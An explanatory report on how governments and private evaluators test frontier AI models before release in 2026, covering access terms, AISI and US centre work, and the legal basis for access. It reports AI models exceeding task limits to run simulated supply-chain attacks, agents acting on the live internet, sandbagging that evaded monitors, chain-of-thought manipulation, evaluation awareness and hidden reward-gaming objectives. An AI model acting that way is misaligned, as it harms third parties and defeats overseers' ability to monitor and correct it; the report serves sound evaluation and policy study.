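# Government testing before release and public disclosure at the launch of frontier AI models

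## Who tests a frontier model before launch, and what is published with it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In 2026 the term covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series and Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, among others. Before launching such a model, a company tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Often the company also gives a government body or a private organization early access to run its own tests. At launch the company publishes some of the findings, usually in a long technical document.

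Companies adopted this practice under voluntary promises made in 2023 and 2024. In the United States and the United Kingdom, outside access to models still depends mostly on voluntary agreements.

### The stages of a rollout

A model reaches the public in steps. Through most of these steps, the developer keeps full power to change or withdraw the model. If the last step is publishing the weights, the developer permanently loses that power.

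The developer first trains the model, using computers to adjust its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it performs well. At this stage nobody outside the company has the model, and the developer can still retrain it, add protections or stop. According to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that Astra needed extra safety layers during development as well as at release. That autumn the company also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

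Next, the developer's staff start using the model for programming, research and office work. The public doesn't see this stage, though a capable model can already do damage from inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment. The developer can still drop the model quietly at this stage. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, it told Bloomberg, the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public on November 17.

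Outside testers usually get access before launch, and their window can be short. SecureBio, a private organization that tests AI models for biological risk, gives its dates in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on October 26, sent first findings on October 30, got changed versions of the model on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, 22 days after SecureBio first got access.

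Some models then go through a limited preview, in which only selected customers can use them. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. The public launch followed on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). During a preview, the developer can shorten the list of customers, tighten the protections or withdraw the model, with little effect on the wider public.

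General availability means anyone with an account can use the model. It still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can replace it overnight or switch it off. A government can sometimes force the developer to do so at this stage too. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, and Anthropic's model went offline.

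Once a developer posts an open-weight model for download, anyone can copy the weights, run the model on their own machines and train away its protections. The developer can publish a better version, but neither the developer nor a government can recall the old one, so any fault that testers find after release remains in the copies people already have.

### Who tests, and what they want to know

The developer runs the widest range of tests because it has to decide whether the product is fit to sell and which protections its own rules require. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), health advice, invented facts, deception of users, and whether a monitor can follow the model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehavior.

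A public body that tests models has a narrower interest. It wants to know how much a model would add to the abilities of a hostile state, a criminal or a terrorist. A well-protected product is the wrong thing to test for this, and developers frequently give the US testing center versions with reduced or removed protections, according to a May 2026 press release from the center, then called CAISI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Part of the government's interest is also in knowing what exists, since the same release lists the state of international AI competition among the things the agreements should help it understand.

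Private evaluators are organizations outside both the developer and the government, and they tend to specialize. SecureBio covers biology. Apollo Research, which has its own section in the GPT-6 Astra card, tested alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Others, including METR, also examine a developer's safety practices, and some now embed evaluators inside the company. All of them depend on the developer's cooperation. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the AI companies "can limit their access and dispense with their evaluations".

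### The documents and the vocabulary

At launch, developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards in a long document called a system card, which some developers call a model card. It is separate from the launch announcement, which is advertising. OpenAI published both for GPT-6.2. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with claims of better professional work at lower cost, and "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of its seven headings, just before prices. The system card has separate sections on training data, internal deployment, biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, safeguards and threat modeling.

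The system card is based on a safety framework, the developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, with levels such as High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High, but treated the model as High and applied the matching safeguards. Fifteen months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The AI blogger Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High level for AI self-improvement.

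Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, account checks and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. A tester can switch some of them off to see how well the others work alone. SecureBio did this with GPT-6.2 Astra when testing whether the model would help someone evade the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With the biological filters off, there was only the model's own training to block the requests, and an early version refused just 2.1% of them. Earlier models at the same stage had refused them all. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused 100%. Versions with the full set of protections had refused every request throughout, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the weakness. It mattered because attackers can sometimes bypass the filters, and because OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

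Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions for this, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK institute's warning that cheap tests may understate a model's cyber abilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive. A system card's readers therefore often cannot tell whether a poor score reflects a weak model or inadequate elicitation.

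The harness is the software around a model in a test, which gives the model tools, memory and a number of attempts. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a toolkit for building such tests. What the harness records also matters. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only whether an agent had ended up booking the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way.

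Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behavior. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

### The public bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of the government evaluators whose budgets are available. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI reports on its website that it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before and after launch. Besides weapons and hacking, it studies whether models behave as intended, whether people could keep control of one that did not, and how AI systems might influence people's beliefs. It has no direct regulatory powers.

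The US counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In late September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and by October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its core work is still testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

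The US center is small. In November 2026 the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. In July, Transformer had put the British budget at almost six times the American one. The two outlets may be counting different things, but by either figure the United States, which produces most frontier models, spends far less than Britain on testing them. The center's leadership has also been unstable. The administration removed one director within days of his arrival in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has stood in since. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that three senior officials would leave the center for the White House. Critics worry that closer ties to the White House could politicize the center's findings, while others expect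 those ties to bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the rules for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The British and American bodies work mainly through agreements with developers instead.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies signed the first set of promises, which the White House announced on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. The external testers it mentions are "independent domain experts". The companies promised to work toward sharing information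 with governments, but they did not promise to let governments test their systems.

The companies went further on reporting, undertaking to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety tests they had run. They could withhold results on dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be irresponsible. The scope was also narrow. It covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else released by then, so a company whose new model only matched existing ones did not have to publish a report.

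Governments became involved in testing at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, that November. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement published by the UK government, records that ten countries and the European Union, together with leading AI companies, recognized the importance of jointly testing the next generation of models. The governments acknowledged a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", both before and after deployment. A UK government press release (2023) presented this as a move away from leaving the judgment of safety to the companies alone. A week later, a minister's statement, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2023), welcomed commitments from companies to let the new UK institute test models before deployment. The chair's statement itself contains no pledge by a company to hand over a model. The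 governments planned to share test results with one another where they safely could, but did not promise to publish them.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, the Emirati firm G42 and South Korea's Samsung and Naver, made a third set of promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, added promises that each company would publish a safety framework, define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. This was the first set of promises to tie testing to the decision on release.

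The wording on the role of outsiders was looser. Companies would consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments "as appropriate", and would explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself when these exceptions apply, so outsiders have little basis for showing that it broke the promise.

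### Access, disclosure and the decision to release

Who may test a model, what the public learns, and who decides on release are separate questions, and answering one does not necessarily settle the others. People often conflate them in public debate.

Developers mostly decide who gets to test their models before launch. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company, although the system card for GPT-6 Astra, published only weeks earlier, had included the institute's tests. Even when a government body does get access, the public may not see its findings. The US center kept testing models after the administration stopped it in June 2026 from publishing its assessments. A developer can also publish a long system card for a model that no outsider has tested.

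The people who test a model or read the results may not be the ones who decide whether to release it. SecureBio could point out a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI decided how to fix it and when to launch. The US government blocked Mythos and Fable, apparently only days after its own center had tested the model. Transformer found that those tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders.

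## How a government evaluator tests a model before release

Pre-release access is permission to test a model before it is generally available. What a tester can learn depends on the terms of that access. One tester may get three days with a nearly finished model and see only its answers, while another gets several weeks, a version without its safeguards, and a view of the model's reasoning. The most important terms are which version of the model the developer provides, which safeguards it removes, what interface it offers, how long the access lasts, and what the tester may report afterwards.

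### The five terms of access

Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, saving snapshots called checkpoints. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to repair faults, but the results may not hold for the model that customers use. Testing a late one avoids that problem but leaves little time for repairs. Checkpoints can differ greatly. SecureBio received two versions of GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks apart, and one failed its DNA-screening test while the other passed.

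Developers often weaken or remove a model's safeguards for the US center so that testers can measure how much harm the model could do if those safeguards failed. Testing how well the safeguards hold requires leaving them on, as they will be for customers. AISI runs this second kind of test by timing how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

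Some interfaces return only the model's answers, while others also show its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, or which layer of protection blocked a request. OpenAI showed four private red-teaming firms where its safeguards had blocked their requests to GPT-6 Astra, so they could search for weak points more systematically than a customer could. The firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's own criteria for a serious one. The US agreements support testing in classified environments, presumably so that officials can use secret knowledge about weapons that they couldn't send to a company's servers.

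Some outside testers get no access to a model before release, some get less than a week, and some get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, the private evaluator that tests alignment, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Apollo found low rates of misbehavior but told OpenAI that these were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, partly because it had so little time and partly because the model so often recognized that it was being tested.

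The terms of a test also determine who may report the findings. The tester may be free to publish them, the developer may publish a summary on the tester's behalf, or the tester may have to keep them inside government. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra first became public in a section of OpenAI's system card, and AISI's separate report came out 25 days later.

### Agreement, handover, testing and repair

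A government test starts with an agreement. The US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The US government now has pre-release access to models from five major developers, according to the headline of The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

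The agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterward, and joint research. According to CAISI, they also support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a developer may act on a finding but has not promised to. Evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. CAISI can hardly employ specialists in every kind of weapon on its small budget, so borrowing them from other agencies makes sense.

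Britain has similar partnerships. On the same day in May, AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It had expanded its work with Google DeepMind the previous December. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access to them. Later that year, their institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19 and of OpenAI's o1 on December 18, according to AISI's publication list. Joint testing saves the developer from preparing two separate handovers and lets each institute check the other's methods.

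The developer then gives the testers access to the model, normally by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting the testers send requests remotely. The developer may also share information about the training data, its own test results and the protections it plans to use. This information helps testers interpret what they see and look for gaps in the developer's testing. Sharing it also exposes trade secrets, so developers have a reason to limit what they share.

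The testers then prepare an isolated environment, called a sandbox, in which the model can act without touching real systems. Fully isolating a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform to see what the agent could work out about its surroundings. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

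During the test, the evaluator must decide how much computing power to allow for each attempt. AI models process text in fragments called tokens, and a model that may use more of them can try more approaches, find its mistakes and start again. AISI found that raising the usual token limits changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be progressing. One of the institute's responses is a tool that runs a test until the estimate is stable.

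Testers also have to review what the model did, since a final score can mislead. A model that reaches the goal in a way the designers didn't intend may get full marks for an ability it doesn't have. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Finally, the testers give their findings to the developer, which may change the model or its filters and send back a new version. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described this as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Universal jailbreaks have come to take longer to find, which is consistent with that, but developers were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons, and nobody has separated the two effects.

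### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests of what the model could do when someone told it to attack and gave it network access.

AISI tested the model before any general release. In mid-May, Anthropic was still describing it as too powerful for one, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says AISI had early access, but that doesn't establish whether the tests came before the announcement.

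AISI began with short exercises in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. But these exercises test one skill at a time, and a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order. So AISI had built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

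The model made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed all 32 steps in three of them. No earlier model had completed all 32. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model finishes three of them, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more useful for comparing models because it includes progress made in failed attempts. Shah reports that in a retest in May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, but the rise from three to six could be luck. The stronger sign of progress was that the new checkpoint also finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

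The April version of the model had failed Cooling Tower, a test built around industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding much from that failure, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network and never properly reached the industrial part.

The Last Ones had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems where the attacker already has network access. The results are also a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens, since it was still improving when it reached the token limit.

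### A harder network, and a test that expired at once

AISI said in its Mythos report that it would need simulations with real defenses, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It published results from one such simulation, Zero Energy, on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with much stronger security and no planted route in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

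GPT-6.2 Astra completed the task in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated technical problem cut GPT-6 Astra's other run short. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, but the difference from a model that always failed is clear without a statistical test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

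AISI had planned to use the test for several months. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models passed it the first time the institute tried them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI told the same outlet that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI therefore tested the model before its launch on November 17, and the results came out two weeks after the launch.

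Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well with the simulation software. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. But according to Help Net Security, AISI also thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

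### GPT-6 Astra and the attacks nobody asked for

The tests above measure what a model can do when instructed (capability), whereas AISI's alignment test of GPT-6 Astra measured what the model tends to do unasked (propensity). The alignment test must have taken place before launch, because OpenAI included the main findings in the system card it published with the model on September 3, 2026.

AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would go outside a cybersecurity challenge and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It designed the test after models had attacked real open-source projects during security exercises. The challenge was difficult, earlier attempts at it had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra could reach, so nothing it did affected a real system.

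Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates from AISI's report of September 28. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. AISI had turned off the classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

In the system card, the model showed the behavior less often, in 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions didn't mention internet access. If the two samples were of similar size, chance alone would not produce a gap between 12% and 29.2%. AISI may have changed the test or the definition of an attack between the two publications. Until someone explains the difference, it is safest to compare models only within the September 28 report. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

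The wording of the instructions mattered far more than that discrepancy. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model attacked in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Careful instructions can therefore reduce attacks, but a single rate means little without the exact text of the task, because a company could get a reassuring rate by adding a sentence to the instructions.

The result is more troubling because the model often exceeded the limits of its task after considering them in its reasoning, which it did in every run of a subset chosen as more likely to produce the behavior. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had recognized that they were automated. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The model with the most attacks was therefore also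 the only one that sought approval, so it is hard to describe simply as the most reckless of the three.

AISI's main doubt was whether the model behaved as it did because it had noticed the simulation. The model often considered that possibility and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the fake environment. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. However, OpenAI notes in its card that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly called parts of their environment simulated and then acted against real targets. A second AISI test in the same round looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none.

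### How deep access must go

Most of these results came from giving a model tasks and watching what it did. With the simplest form of access, often called black-box or query-only access, the tester can do little more than send inputs and receive outputs. Whether that is enough depends on what the tester wants to know.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than query a model. One bad answer proves that a fault exists, but queries can't prove that a model has no faults, because it accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Access to the weights improves the search. A tester can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model toward a harmful answer, instead of guessing, and can examine the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Casper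 and colleagues also wanted auditors to have other information, including how the developer built the model and what data went into it.

Fine-tuning access gives a tester more than queries but less than full access to the weights. The tester trains the model a little further on chosen examples, which can recover abilities that the developer tried to suppress. This test matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. In October 2026, AISI studied open-weight models for protein research whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The method was effective, but its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. A tester who could only send queries would have missed that weakness.

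Access to the model's chain of thought is also valuable. In the Astra tests, AISI could have counted the attacks without it, but could not have known that the model had considered the limits of its task beforehand, or that it had recognized an automated reply and carried on. Apollo could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often models mention that they are in a test. OpenAI's own staff had access to the chain of thought and to internal safeguard policies while they searched for jailbreaks, and the company describes this as a significant advantage in finding weaknesses. Government testers would probably benefit from the same access.

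But the chain of thought is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was of similar length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model with this control could in principle keep something out of its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra also writes a shorter chain of thought than its predecessor and more often leaves out the information a monitor needs. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought, which strengthens the case for letting outsiders study a model's internal activity.

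In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the best-known experiment on deep access, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. The model learned to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the automated graders used in training, including things that users would not want. Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not.

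This is suggestive, but four teams are a very small sample, and they differed in their members as well as their access. The training data also made the task easier than it might be in practice. The researchers had taught the model about the graders' flaws partly through documents that described them, so a team could find strong clues by searching the data. A goal that emerged by accident would probably not be described there. The experiment shows that deep access can reveal something that queries miss, but not how often it would do so in a model that nobody had tampered with.

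Developers have serious reasons to resist giving evaluators deeper access to a model. Each additional person or system with access to the weights is another opportunity for theft, and a rival who stole them would get the result of an enormous investment. Deeper access also makes it easier to tamper with a model or work out how it was built. Casper and colleagues answered that a developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run approved operations remotely, or invite auditors to a secure site. Auditors would have legal duties of confidentiality like those in financial auditing. These measures reduce the risk of theft, but each adds cost and still requires trust in the people involved.

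Testing can itself cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations. In 10 of the challenge's 122 runs, which used several models, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, AISI had allowed live internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers, and had disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying ability. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Making the test realistic also made it dangerous, and a developer can reasonably ask how well a government would protect a model's weights.

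The other objection is that testing takes too much time, computing power and skilled labour. A median run of Zero Energy with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator could not have completed two in succession in the three days Apollo had. An evaluator can do several runs at once, but each needs computing power, and someone has to read the transcripts. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, and that covers only the model under attack. Studying a model's internals requires even scarcer resources, because few people know how to do it.

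Querying a model with its safeguards off and a large budget seems mostly enough to test a capability, such as whether the model can take over a simulated network. But an evaluator who sees only the model's answers is poorly placed to tell whether it has hidden goals or is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so in ways that escaped even monitors built to detect it.

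### What governments publish

Besides the Mythos and Astra results, AISI has published an evaluation of GPT-5.5, comparisons of open and closed models, research on test methods and the report on its own incident. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing, and the government said the report would appear regularly. According to the report, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

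Publication also lets others act on the findings. When the Zero Energy results were published, the National Cyber Security Centre warned that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and told organizations to disconnect systems that didn't need to be online. That advice would have been harder to justify if the test had stayed confidential. Ministers may still see results first. According to TRT Haber, AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before publishing them.

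AISI publishes only some of its findings, however. Its site doesn't show which models it tested without reporting on them, or what it told developers in private, so the lack of a report on a model isn't evidence that AISI found nothing. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker.

The American record is thinner. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but a month later the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. One joint result still came out in July, when Britain's AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, that it had carried out with the US center. They found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, a finding that US officials had no obvious reason to withhold.

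The Associated Press reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the news agency that decisions about AI safety were of "immense public consequence" and that officials should explain them publicly. When the agency asked the White House about the testing center in November, the White House sent a statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and did not answer the agency's specific questions.

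## Voluntary, pressured and legally required access

No law required the developers to take part in any of the government tests described so far, although some may have had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

A government can learn about an unreleased model in four legally distinct ways. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer provides the model and may stop at any time. A duty to report requires the developer to share the results of its own tests, but the model stays with the company. If officials have the power to demand access, they can test the model themselves even if the developer objects, but the developer may still release it. Under a licensing system, the developer may not release the model until officials consent.

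A developer's tests may be too limited to show how well its model can attack a network. If the developer only has to report its results, officials receive the same misleading result it did. Officials who can demand access to the model can run a better test and discover the problem, but they can't stop the launch unless another law lets them. A licensing requirement would let officials block the launch.

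Real arrangements can be harder to classify. A company that needs the government's contracts and export permissions may comply with a request it could lawfully refuse. Much of the American debate since June 2026 has been about whether developers are now in that position.

### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold above public estimates for any model then in use. They had to disclose training they had planned or begun, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense.

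The order didn't require developers to let officials test a model, or to wait for an answer before launching it. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it.

The advantage of using computing power as the threshold was that a developer could work out before training whether the order would apply. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), policy consultant Michelle De Mooy describes the drawbacks: a developer can stay just under such a limit, better algorithms make it out of date, and further training after the main run can give a model new abilities at little cost. The next order replaced the public number with a secret test of what the model can do.

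### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Most of it concerns defending government and private computer systems. Section 3 covers access to new models. It gave the responsible agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the arrangements.

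Section 3(a) directs the agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The definition depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't be sure in advance whether a new model will be covered, though officials may share their assessments "as appropriate".

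The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director also decides which models cross it. De Mooy reads it as giving the director both decisions. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies must consult.

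Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned handover to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the developers' secrets, and work with the government to choose those partners.

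Under the order, the government gets the model first, then the trusted partners, then everyone else, and the 30 days end when the partners get it. Many reports shorten the middle clause to 30 days before public release. De Mooy writes of 30 days before release, and the summary attached to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews for the government before models reach the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for the partners, the public would get the model about six weeks after the government did. The order also sets no minimum, so a single day of access would satisfy it.

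The early partners are supposed to be defenders. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models, and they could use a head start to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. Choosing the partners also gives officials a say in which of a company's customers get commercially valuable early access to its best product.

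Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under a clause near its end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer couldn't sue under the order. The order also doesn't specify what happens when the 30 days run out, or what officials may do if they dislike what they find.

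### What the government did next

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls rest on older law and are unrelated to Section 3. They barred Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic took the models offline for everyone, probably because an online service can't easily check each user's nationality. The shutdown lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count. Universities, hospitals and banks that had built on the models learned that the government could cut off a supplier without warning.

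This was compulsory, but it wasn't a demand for access, and it came after release. CAISI already had access under its voluntary agreement.

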